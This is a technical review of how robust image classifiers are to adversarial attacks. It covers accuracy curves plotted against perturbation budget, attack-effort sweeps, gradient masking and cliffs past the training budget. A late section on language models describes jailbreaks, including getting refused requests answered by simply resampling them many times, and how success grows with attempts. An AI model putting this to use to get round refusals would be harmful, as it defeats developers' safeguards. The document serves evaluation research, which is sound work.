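At large perturbation budgets, the accuracy curve mostly tests whether the attack works. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 (51/255) already makes most images unrecognisable. How much of the curve describes useful robustness depends on the budget at which the correct label changes.

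An attack can pass both checks and still be weak. Suppose an attack overestimates every distance for model A by half. Its curve still falls steadily and reaches zero, but A scores 70% instead of 60% at the nominal budget of 8/255, and 30% instead of 20% at 16/255. The first score is too high by a sixth and the second by half. Weak attacks can therefore inflate headroom more than they inflate the benchmark score.

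### Curves that cross

Measuring accuracy as a function of the perturbation budget predates the current interest in image classifiers. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017), which first appeared in 2014, tested spam filters while letting the attacker change more and more words in each message. The filters added up a weight for every word present, and the attacker knew the weights. The attacker started with the words whose weights were largest in absolute value, disguising those typical of spam and inserting those typical of legitimate mail. This attack is optimal for such filters, so the resulting curves are exact.

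The researchers compared eight filters, made from two learning methods and four vocabulary sizes, on 10,000 emails. Without an attack, they performed almost identically. Under attack, their accuracy fell at very different rates, and all of them failed completely once the attacker could change somewhere between 30 and 50 words. One filter with a vocabulary of 20,000 words was clearly the best at every level of attack, an advantage that could not have been predicted from the test without an attack.

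*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) applied the same approach to detectors of malicious PDF files and also varied the attacker's knowledge. A later review, *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), called such plots security evaluation curves. One of its examples is the vision system of a humanoid robot, which had to recognise 28 kinds of household object. A defence that rejected inputs unlike the training data helped against small perturbations but not against larger ones, and it caused some extra errors when there was no attack.

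The name "robustness curve" comes from Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*. They plotted the error rate, so their curves rise where the ones here fall. They wanted to know how much the choice of norm matters. For a linear classifier, which labels an input by the sign of w·x + b, moving every value by ε in its worst direction changes that sum by ε Σ|wᵢ|. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation is therefore

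r(x) = |w·x + b| ÷ Σ|wᵢ|.

For the ℓ2 norm, the numerator is the same and the denominator is √(Σ wᵢ²). Both denominators are constants, so changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve.

When a decision boundary is curved, the way accuracy falls as ε grows can depend on the norm. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabolic boundary. Under ℓ2, the classifier's accuracy collapses all at once when ε reaches 1, while under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ it declines in steps. A network's accuracy could therefore decline gradually past its nominal budget in one norm and drop suddenly in another.

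Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, then showed that the choice of ε can change which model looks best. They took small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained by different methods. Converted from error rates, their ℓ∞ results were:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
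| Training on a provable bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin penalty with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin penalty for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation budget of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. All three budgets are within the range that papers of the time used for CIFAR-10.

Risse and colleagues also proved that such reversals can occur any number of times. For any two finite lists of budgets with no value in common, they can construct a dataset and two classifiers, both perfectly accurate without an attack, so that one is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other at every budget on the second. The construction places clumps of data points at alternating distances from the two decision boundaries, so that as the budget grows, first one classifier and then the other misclassifies a clump under attack.

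The theorem concerns artificial data, but Dong and colleagues found that the accuracy curves of two well-known networks also cross twice. One network was adversarially trained by the method Mądry and colleagues introduced. The other used TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on unaltered pictures against stability under perturbation. Without an attack, the Mądry network was more accurate, at 87.3% against 84.9%. Under an iterated gradient attack at 8/255, the training budget of both, it was less accurate, at 48.3% against 56.8%. At 0.15, or about 38/255, it was ahead again. The second crossing matters less than the first, because at nearly five times the training budget many of the pictures must be hard to recognise.

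### Thirty models under four norms

The most extensive study of these curves is by Scionis and colleagues (July 2026). They tested 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, using 1,000 images for each combination of model and norm. The norms were ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0, which counts how many values change, regardless of how much.

They began with a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, which they also restarted from random points and aimed at particular wrong labels. For each picture, the smallest distance that any attack in the pool finds is the best available estimate of r(x). They call the curve built from these distances the attack frontier. Running the whole pool takes a lot of compute, so they looked for combinations of attacks that need less and still come close to the frontier.

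Attack effort was measured in queries, where one query is a single forward or backward pass through the network. A greedy procedure started with no attacks and repeatedly added whichever extra effort closed the most of the remaining gap per query. Stopping it at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per picture gave three tiers. Each tier includes all the attacks in the tier below, so moving up a tier can lower the measured accuracy curve but cannot raise it.

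The researchers chose the combinations using 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. Even the tier with the fewest queries came close to the frontier. On a scale where 100% means reaching the frontier, the average under ℓ∞ rose from 99.3% at 4,000 queries to 99.6% at 12,000. Under ℓ1 it rose from 97.8% to 98.9%.

AutoAttack measures accuracy at only one budget per run, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the points to compare it with their curves. At 12,000 queries, their combination did at least as well over the whole curve on all 13 test models under ℓ1, on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞. At the nominal ℓ∞ budget alone, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 percentage points. That gap is small given that the combination also produces the rest of the curve, but it would matter in a contest for first place on a leaderboard.

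The attacks in the pool all rely on gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that defences which hide or distort their gradients would therefore look better than they are.

#### An index based on area

Scionis and colleagues use the area under the curve to rank models without choosing an ε. This area is the average of r(x) over all pictures, because each of the N pictures adds 1/N to the accuracy until ε reaches r(x). In the earlier example, it is 9.7 for model A and 13.2 for model B, in units of 1/255.

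They then imagine a composite model that does as well on each picture as the best real model in the collection. Its curve is the defence frontier. The Defense Optimality Index, or DOI, divides a model's area by the area under this frontier:

DOI(f) = average of r_f(x) ÷ average of max_g r_g(x),

where g runs over all the models. If the lists for A and B give the same ten pictures in the same order, the composite has an average of 13.7. A then has an index of 71% and B of 96%, although both score 60% at 8/255.

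Here are the results at 12,000 queries for six of the CIFAR-10 models, with each model's rank among the 20:

| Model | Norm used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 36.0% (13th) | 25.5% (14th) | 54.2% (16th) | 87.7% (1st) |
| C4 | ℓ∞ | 37.4% (11th) | 27.6% (12th) | 58.3% (9th) | 83.8% (2nd) |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 50.1% (5th) | 64.1% (2nd) | 82.0% (1st) | 54.5% (12th) |
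| C8 | ℓ1 | 63.4% (3rd) | 81.9% (1st) | 73.9% (3rd) | 43.3% (16th) |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 64.6% (2nd) | 60.0% (3rd) | 60.4% (7th) | 45.6% (15th) |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 72.2% (1st) | 17.3% (18th) | 19.9% (18th) | 13.5% (18th) |

Robustness past the stated budget in one norm is poor evidence of robustness in another. The best model in each norm was trained for that norm. C6 has the largest area under the accuracy curve for ℓ∞, but it classifies only 7.8% of images correctly at the usual ℓ1 budget of 12. Even C9, which was trained for three norms at once, ranks near the bottom for ℓ∞. On ImageNet, however, three networks from one research group, all trained for ℓ∞, rank near the top in all four norms.

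The index did not depend much on the number of queries. In six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm, the models ranked in the same order at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

#### Reversals past the nominal budget

Two pairs of models show that accuracy at a single budget can be misleading, since even a lead that is large by leaderboard standards can disappear at larger budgets. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, model C19 leads C9 by 70.3% to 58.9% at the nominal budget of 0.5, but C9 overtakes it at larger budgets and has a slightly larger area under the whole curve. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, I3 leads I1 by 54.1% to 45.3% at 4/255 but falls behind at larger budgets. Their indices are almost equal, at 75.0% and 74.1%.

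However, the ImageNet pair is the only ℓ∞ pair that Scionis and colleagues observed to reverse order beyond the nominal budget. The thirty models form 235 same-dataset pairs. So for ℓ∞, the norm used for most published scores, the model that is ahead at the nominal budget usually seems to stay ahead at larger budgets. This weakens the case against ranking models at a single ε, but it doesn't show how much accuracy any model keeps as the budget grows, because two curves can both fall steeply without crossing.

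Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models by AutoAttack accuracy at ten budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞ all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. These changes seem larger than the count of reversals suggests, for several reasons. They cover the whole range of budgets, including those below the nominal one, where ordinary accuracy has more influence on the ranking. At very large budgets, almost every model's accuracy is close to zero, so a few images can shift a model by several places. The CIFAR-10 collection also mixes models trained for different norms. Only four of the 20 were trained solely for ℓ2, and a leaderboard restricted to such models might be much more stable.

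#### How C6 can trail and still come first

C6, a 2021 network by Sven Gowal and colleagues, has 66.7% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, slightly below the more recent C4 (67.9%) and C19 (67.8%). But C6 has the highest ℓ∞ index of all the models, at 87.7%, compared with 83.8% for C4 and 83.7% for C19. The index uses the same denominator for every model, so the average r(x) is about 5% larger for C6 than for C4 or C19.

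These results are consistent because the score at 8/255 depends only on whether r(x) is above or below 8/255. A picture with r(x) = 9/255 and one with r(x) = 30/255 count equally toward that score, but the second adds more than three times as much to the area. C6 trails C4 by only 12 of the 1,000 pictures, and moderately larger distances on many others can easily outweigh that deficit.

It is harder to say where on the curve C6 makes up the difference. On C4, 67.9% of pictures withstand 8/255, so C4's average r(x) must be at least 5.4/255. If C6 gained all its extra area below 8/255, it would have to lead there by an average of at least three percentage points, then lose that lead before reaching 8/255. An advantage at larger budgets seems likelier, and would mean that C6 has more headroom. But the curves would then cross at a budget above 8/255, and Scionis and colleagues report only the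 ImageNet crossing. The area alone can't show where C6 gains its advantage, which is a serious weakness in a measure of headroom.

### One budget or the whole curve

In 2020 most researchers still tested at very few budgets. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences and found that 12 reported results for only one ε. Five others used a few arbitrary values, and only five covered a full range.

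There are good reasons to report accuracy at a single perturbation budget ε. Every model on a RobustBench track faces the same test at the same budget, so readers can compare a new score with one from years ago. A fixed ε also matches what defenders claim, and it takes less computation than a curve of accuracy against ε. Risse and colleagues conceded that computing such curves for the best classifiers and large datasets takes a great deal of computation.

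The number of queries required has become less of an obstacle. One AutoAttack run on C4 at 8/255 took about 6,700 queries per picture, and the largest combination of Scionis and colleagues produces the entire curve with 12,000. AutoAttack needs far fewer queries on weak models, as few as 192 for a network that fails on everything, but weak models are also easy to dismiss by other means. The 4,000-query tier is enough to reject many of them. When Scionis and colleagues tested C9 under ℓ∞ at this tier, its curve already lay entirely below the 12,000-query curve of C6. More queries could only have lowered it further, so they could reject C9 after a third of the queries.

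This shortcut works only for rejecting a model. If C9 had come out ahead at 4,000 queries, its lead might have disappeared with more attack effort. Even the rejection depends on the attacks used, because C6's curve is also an upper bound, and a new attack that works especially well on C6 could reverse the order.

The curve includes the familiar score at 8/255, so publishing it does not make models harder to compare. Replacing that score with the DOI would, because the index depends on which other models are in the collection. Adding a strong model can lower the other models' values even if their robustness has not changed. Scionis and colleagues deal with this by fixing the collection, which is unnecessary for a score such as 67.9% robust accuracy at 8/255.

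### What a single summary hides

Carlini and colleagues suggest the mean or median of r(x) as the most useful single number when the attacker has no fixed budget. The mean is the area under the curve, so a curve that falls gradually can have the same mean as one that drops suddenly. Imagine a third model for which all ten pictures have r(x) = 9.7/255, which gives it the same mean as A. Its accuracy is 100% at 8/255 and 0% at 10/255, whereas A's is 60% at 8/255, 30% at 10/255 and 20% at 16/255, so A has some headroom and the third model has almost none. Scionis and colleagues point out this limitation themselves and advise choosing between two defences by the part of the curve that matters for the intended use.

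The median leaves out even more of the right-hand side. Model A has a median of 9/255, and raising its four largest distances to any value would not change it. Dong and colleagues found a median of 0.030 for the standard adversarially trained network and 0.037 for TRADES under the same iterated attack. The median and the score at 8/255 both favour TRADES, and neither shows that the order reverses at larger budgets.

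Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, proposed a different kind of area, the adversarial hypervolume. For each perturbation size, it measures how far the network's confidence in the right label exceeds its confidence in the most likely wrong one, in the worst case an attack can find, counting negative values as zero. Adding these values up over all sizes up to a chosen maximum shows how quickly confidence falls before the label changes. The total can distinguish between weak defences whose robust accuracy is almost the same. But if the chosen maximum is the nominal budget, it contains no information about headroom.

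A more direct summary of headroom would be the share of robust accuracy that remains when the budget doubles, ρ(2ε) ÷ ρ(ε). With a nominal budget of 8/255, this share is one third for model A and two thirds for model B. It would still not show that A loses half its robust accuracy by 10/255 and then declines only slowly.

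## Strengthening the attack at a fixed budget

Measured robust accuracy depends on the perturbation budget ε and the attacker's effort, which are easy to confuse. The budget limits how much the attacker may change a picture, so a larger ε gives the attacker new pictures to try. Effort is how thoroughly the attacker searches the pictures within that limit. It includes the number of gradient steps, restarts and queries, as well as the choice of loss function.

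At a fixed ε, each test picture either has a misclassified variant within the budget or it doesn't, so the true robust accuracy ρ(ε) doesn't depend on how long anyone searches. Let A(n) be the accuracy measured after n units of attack effort, counting a picture as broken once any attempt has succeeded. A(n) cannot rise as n grows or fall below ρ(ε), so an attack-strength sweep must level off. The plateau may still be far above ρ(ε), because an attack can stop finding new errors long before it has found them all.

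Even a plateau exactly at ρ(ε) is not evidence of headroom. A perfect attack at 8/255 would level off at 60% on both of the ten-picture models A and B described earlier, and more effort at that budget would not show that B has more headroom.

### The MNIST sweep of 2017

Mądry and colleagues published an early sweep for a network they had adversarially trained on MNIST digits. The budget was 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. This is much larger than 8/255, but people can often still read a digit after changes of that size. The network's accuracy was 98.8% without an attack.

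| Attack | Restarts | Gradient computations per picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | – | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Fifty times as much computation lowered accuracy under PGD from 93.2% to 89.3%. This 3.9-point drop increased the error rate by more than half, from 6.8% to 10.7%. Accuracy was still falling at the end of the sweep, when going from 40 steps to 100 with 20 restarts lowered it by 1.1 points.

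Later attacks show roughly how low the accuracy could be pushed. In their *MNIST Challenge* (2017), the same researchers invited others to attack a network they had trained by the same method, and they released its weights some months later. It may not be the network in the table, so the two sets of figures can't be compared exactly. PGD with 100 steps reduced this network's accuracy to 92.52%, and 50 restarts reduced it to 89.62%. Other people's attacks reduced it to 88.79% in August 2018, 88.06% in early 2019 and 88.00% in August 2021. Nearly four years of new methods thus caused errors on another 162 of the 10,000 test digits, only six of them in the last two and a half years.

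One entry on that leaderboard, at 88.25%, used no gradients. The square attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in *Square Attack* (2019), changes a randomly placed square of the picture and keeps the change if it moves the network's output closer to a misclassification. They ran it 50 times per digit, with up to 20,000 queries each time. Random search and gradient methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement to within a fraction of a percentage point is better evidence of the network's true robust accuracy than the flattening of any single sweep. That accuracy is very probably close to 88% at ε = 0.3, but these results don't establish what it is at ε = 0.31.

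### The doubling test

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the number of steps, at least for a few inputs, and continuing until the plot levels off. They also suggest doubling the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, the original number was too small. The MNIST sweep fails a similar test, since running two and a half times as many steps broke more digits.

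The number of steps an attack needs is roughly proportional to ε and inversely proportional to the step size. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255, with steps of 1/255, gradient-based attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. If a researcher doubles ε without changing the step size or the number of steps, the attack may converge at the nominal budget but not at the larger one, which would make the network appear more robust past its budget than it is.

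Testing a defence with 1,000 steps is worthwhile even if 100 nearly suffice. Carlini and colleagues argue that few reasonable threat models allow an attacker 100 steps but not 1,000. An attacker who has the weights runs the search on their own computer, where the defender can neither see nor limit it, and submits only the finished picture. Cryptographers measure the computation an attack needs as a power of two, and ten times the computation adds just over three to the exponent, a trivial difference by their standards. A defence that works only against short searches therefore stops almost no attackers. Some networks have needed even longer searches, of a million gradient steps. An attacker who can see only the network's outputs, however, often needs more than 100,000 queries, which a company running the network could notice.

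Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, give an example of how much an unconverged attack can hide. They re-examined a defence that combines several networks and trains them to differ in their predictions. Its developers had tested it on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of ε/10 each, which is barely enough to cross from the original picture to the edge of the budget. At ε = 0.01, the measured accuracy fell as follows:

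| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD as originally run | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining pictures | 0% |

Most of this decline needed no new idea, and a doubling test would probably have given a warning. The last seven points needed a method that did not exist when the defence came out.

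### False plateaus

The doubling test fails completely when the gradient carries no useful information, a condition known as gradient masking. The simplest case comes from rounding. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives the correct label. The network computes these probabilities from raw scores called logits. If z_i is the logit of class i, the gradient is

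∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_(i≠y) p_i ∇z_i.

Every term in the gradient shrinks towards zero as p_y approaches 1. Suppose the correct logit exceeds all the others by 110. The other classes then get probabilities of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the computed gradient is exactly zero. PGD takes the sign of zero, which is zero, and the image doesn't change. A sweep over the number of steps is therefore flat, because extra steps have no effect.

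Dividing all the logits by 10 doesn't change any label, because the largest logit remains the largest. The gap is now 11, the other probabilities are around 10⁻⁵, and the gradient is no longer zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and rescaling the logits alone made PGD work much better. For AutoAttack, they designed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. It divides the gap between the correct logit and the largest wrong one by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits.

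#### When restarts run out

Masking can also leave gradients that are large but misleading. Logit squeezing is a cheap training method that penalises large logits, usually combined with random noise on the training pictures. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, compared it with adversarial training on MNIST at ε = 0.3:

| PGD attack | Logit squeezing | Adversarial training |
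|---|---|---|
| 40 steps of 0.01 | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| 200 steps of about 0.2 | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| The same, with 10,000 restarts | 5.0% | 88.0% |

The loss of the squeezed network had many local peaks, where PGD got stuck. For some digits, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to a misclassification. In the adversarially trained networks that Mądry and colleagues examined, by contrast, runs from 100,000 starting points ended at nearly the same loss.

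An evaluator who stopped after ten restarts could easily have missed the collapse. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) proposes squeezing as a possible replacement for adversarial training and reports that the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network levelled off at nine restarts. Mosbach and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of their own squeezed CIFAR-10 network from 27.0% to 1.7% at a budget of 16/255, using 400 steps and 100 restarts. The two networks were trained differently, so this doesn't prove that the plateau was false. But squeezing lost 34 points of accuracy on MNIST between one restart and 10,000, so a plateau at nine restarts is little reassurance. As a check on PGD, the 2019 paper also raised the budget to 50/255, where accuracy should have been near zero but was still 14.48%.

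#### Exposing the plateau with another attack

Because masking misleads gradient methods, Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least one attack that doesn't use gradients. An attacker with full access to the weights should do at least as well as one who sees only the outputs. If the attack without gradients does better, the gradient attack is probably broken.

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues failed this check when attackers used a norm for which it had not trained. The researchers had reported quite good accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations as large as 4.5, measured with PGD. *Square Attack* gives these results for smaller ones:

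| ℓ2 budget | PGD, 1 restart | PGD, 10 restarts | PGD, 100 restarts | Square attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 29.8% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

The apparent robustness at a budget of 4.5 was a failure of PGD. Anyone who treated the original curve as a security margin would have relied on protection that was already gone at 3.0. Attacks that don't use gradients are not always strong either. SignHunter, which also uses only the network's outputs, left accuracy at 94.9% at a budget of 2.5.

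Tramèr and colleagues attacked k-winners-take-all, a defence designed to disrupt gradients by setting all but the k largest values in each layer of the network to zero. Tiny changes to the input alter which values are kept, so the loss jumps between small, nearly flat regions, and the gradient describes only the region containing the current picture. They first ran PGD with 400 steps instead of the developers' 40, but the loss fluctuated and the attack seemed to succeed only by chance. They then estimated the overall slope direction at each step from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the picture. With 100 such steps, the accuracy of an adversarially trained version fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone would have done much better, so adding k-winners-take-all had made the network less robust.

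Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined and concluded that, for any proposed attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust. No fixed sweep, however long, can therefore certify a plateau for every future network. AutoAttack is a good minimum test, but they note that it only partially succeeded against two defences that their own attacks broke completely.

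#### Plateaus that are only slightly too high

Networks with no obvious masking can have false plateaus too, though usually smaller ones. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven step sizes on well-known robust networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The loss tended to level off below the value reached by their own version, Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD starts with large steps to explore the permitted region, then halves them when progress slows and resumes from the best point so far. It plans this schedule around the total number of steps, so the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run can differ from a 100-step run.

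They also compared attacks with equal numbers of steps on 43 defended networks. The table gives the average robust accuracy for the most successful setting of ordinary PGD and for Auto-PGD:

| Loss | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Gap between logits | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Gap between logits, independent of scale | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing both the loss and the step schedule lowered the average by 6.3 points without adding any steps, and most of that drop came from the loss. Croce and Hein therefore call the number of iterations a misleading measure of an attack's strength. A sweep over iteration counts alone can look complete even though a better choice for another setting, such as the loss, remains untried.

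### Accuracy plotted against computation

Dong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against ε and also, at a fixed ε, against the number of attack iterations or queries. They regard a network whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 iterations as more resistant than one whose accuracy falls to zero after 10, although both have a robust accuracy of zero. This difference gives no protection against an attacker who has the weights, because anyone who can run 10 steps can run 100. It can matter if the attacker has to send each query to somebody else's server.

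Such curves depend on the attack as well as the network. Dong and colleagues tested a noisy network at 8/255. Its accuracy was 79.7% after one query attack of up to 20,000 queries and 48.6% after another. Under an attack that used gradients and averaged out the noise, it was 23.5%.

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, put distance and computation into a single budget:

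B = ‖δ‖ + θ · T,

where δ is the perturbation, T is the time the attack takes to compute it, and θ is the weight that the attacker gives to time. With θ = 0 this is the usual budget. Suppose one attack needs a perturbation of 0.30 and 0.01 units of time, and another needs 0.24 and 0.10. The second is better at θ = 0. At θ = 2 the totals are 0.32 and 0.44, so the first is better.

The researchers took known attacks apart, recombined the pieces into 576 attacks and tested these on seven datasets. No attack was best at every budget, so they compared each one with a hypothetical attack that matches the best real one at each budget. On MNIST they ran each attack for 1,000 iterations, though most converged in fewer than 100. Even so, the best ℓ∞ attack brought accuracy below 1% with a perturbation of 0.22, while PGD needed 0.29, about a third more.

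The combined budget suits studies of attackers, who trade time against distortion, but it is less suited to measuring headroom because T depends on hardware and programming. A faster graphics processor would lower a network's accuracy at a given B even though the network had not changed. A better way to measure headroom is to keep the two axes separate and increase effort at each ε until accuracy stops falling, as Scionis and colleagues did with their query tiers.

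### Language models and repeated attempts

Researchers have agreed on values of ε for image classifiers because small changes to the pixels rarely change what a picture shows. Language models have no equivalent because an attacker may send any text. Research on their robustness mostly concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce material its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack works. Since there is no distance to vary, the natural alternative is to vary the attacker's effort, measured most simply by the number of attempts k at each request.

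An attack can succeed just by repeating the same request. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A classifier without added noise would give the same picture the same label every time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 responses to each harmful request without changing its wording. Every request succeeded at least once under one method of judging, and half did under a stricter one.

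#### The shape of the curve

If every request had the same chance p of succeeding on each independent attempt, the success rate after k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches 100% very quickly. Measured curves rise more slowly. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), research on repeated jailbreaking has found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts:

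−log ASR(k) ≈ a · k⁻ᵇ,

where ASR is the attack success rate and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The table compares the two formulas for an imaginary model with a success rate of 5% on the first attempt, taking b as 0.3:

| Attempts per request | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every request | 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Power law | 5% | 22% | 47% | 69% | 83% |

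Differences between requests can explain the slower rise. Easy requests succeed within a few attempts, so the requests that still fail are increasingly those with a one-in-a-thousand or one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt. In the later part of the power-law curve, each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the share of requests that have never succeeded. A 5% success rate on a single attempt is therefore a poor predictor of how often a persistent user would succeed.

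#### What counts as a success

It is harder to judge whether a language model's answer is harmful than whether a picture has been mislabelled. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. For one family of attacks, the average success rate was 96.0% when they looked for keywords in the responses and 2.7% when another language model graded the responses against detailed instructions. The figures for repeated sampling, 100% and 50%, came from the same two methods.

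The judge's errors also accumulate with k. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes, then after 100 attempts it will have recorded a success for 63% of requests, even if every response was harmless. Part of the rise in measured success with k may therefore come from the judge's errors. These errors make a model look less robust than it is, whereas the usual problem with classifiers is that a poor attack makes a network look more robust. Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. They therefore recommend giving every attack the same number of responses, checking the judge and reporting how failures build up over repeated attempts.

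#### A margin over what?

At a fixed ε, a classifier has a definite robust accuracy, even if nobody can measure it exactly. The MNIST figure settled near 88%, and it makes sense to ask how much of that accuracy remains at a larger budget. Taken literally, the power law for language models has no such floor, because attack success approaches 100% as k grows. Every model would then have the same worst case, with no robustness left from which to measure a margin.

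The formula may not hold that far. Ten thousand attempts are too few to distinguish a request that would succeed once in ten million attempts from one that would never succeed, so the true curve might level off beyond the data. But nobody has observed such a plateau, so a developer could hardly base a claim on it.

A developer can still set a nominal level by stating a number of attempts in advance. The developer might claim that, for a stated attack and judge, at most 25% of a fixed set of requests succeed within 10 attempts. The imaginary model above would meet this claim, at 22%. Its headroom would then be how slowly the success rate rises past 10 attempts, and it would have little, because the rate reaches 47% at 100 attempts. This headroom is in units of effort, so it is a different quantity from a classifier's headroom in ε.

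Robustness in practice would also depend on whether anyone can limit attackers to the stated number of attempts. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block users after repeated refusals, although they may open new accounts. Once it has released the weights, it cannot control how many attempts they make.

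## How adversarially trained models fail past their training budget

Adversarial training uses only perturbations up to the training budget, ε₀. Networks trained by the same method on different datasets behave very differently just past ε₀. A well-known MNIST network loses most of its robust accuracy when the attack budget exceeds ε₀ by a sixth, while CIFAR-10 networks lose accuracy at about the same rate past ε₀ as below it.

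### Measuring steepness

The share of robust accuracy that remains when the budget doubles has a natural extension to any multiple c of the training budget:

K(c) = ρ(c · ε₀) ÷ ρ(ε₀).

For a network trained at 8/255, K(1.5) is the accuracy at 12/255 divided by the accuracy at 8/255.

The rate of loss relative to what remains shows where in the interval the loss happened:

h(ε) = −ρ′(ε) ÷ ρ(ε).

The hazard rate at a given perturbation budget is the share of still-robust images that fail when the budget grows slightly. Statisticians use the same term in life tables for the share of people alive at a given age who die soon afterwards. If robust accuracy is 50% and falls by 4 percentage points when the budget grows by 1/255, the hazard rate is 8% per 1/255. The same fall from 20% gives a rate of 20% per 1/255.

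Published curves have only a few points, so in practice one computes the average rate between two budgets a and b, ln(ρ(a) ÷ ρ(b)) ÷ (b − a). Multiplying this rate by ε₀ makes it comparable across datasets. If the scaled rate were constant at 1, doubling the budget from ε₀ to 2ε₀ would leave 37% of the robust accuracy. A cliff is a sudden increase in the rate at ε₀.

K(2), the share of its robust accuracy that a network keeps at twice its training budget, is of little use on MNIST. The training budget there is usually 0.3, so K(2) measures accuracy at 0.6, and an attacker with a budget of 0.5 or more can turn every picture the same uniform grey. A network with 87% robust accuracy at 0.3 could therefore keep no more than about 11% of that accuracy at 0.6, however it is trained.

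### The cliff on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues plotted accuracy against ε for an MNIST network trained at ε = 0.3 and a CIFAR-10 network trained at ε = 8/255. They noted a sharp drop on MNIST shortly after 0.3. The CIFAR-10 curve has no visible break at 8/255. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, called the MNIST drop a "harsh cliff". They argued that measuring accuracy at one budget rewards overfitting to that budget, and that researchers should also report how steeply accuracy falls as ε increases.

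*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) reports attacks on the public MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, using the first 1,000 test digits. We can use its results to quantify the cliff. The table gives the lowest accuracy that any of the paper's attacks reached and the average rate at which accuracy fell since the previous row, with perturbation size scaled so that ε₀ is 1.

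| ε | Robust accuracy | Rate of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 93.7% | – |
| 0.25 | 91.1% | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 87.2% | 0.3 |
| 0.325 | 64.2% | 3.7 |
| 0.35 | 11.7% | 20 |

The rate rises 14-fold as the budget passes 0.3, and then rises again. K(1.5) is at most 13%, because the network has already fallen to that level at 0.35. For about three quarters of the digits, the smallest successful perturbation is between 0.3 and 0.35.

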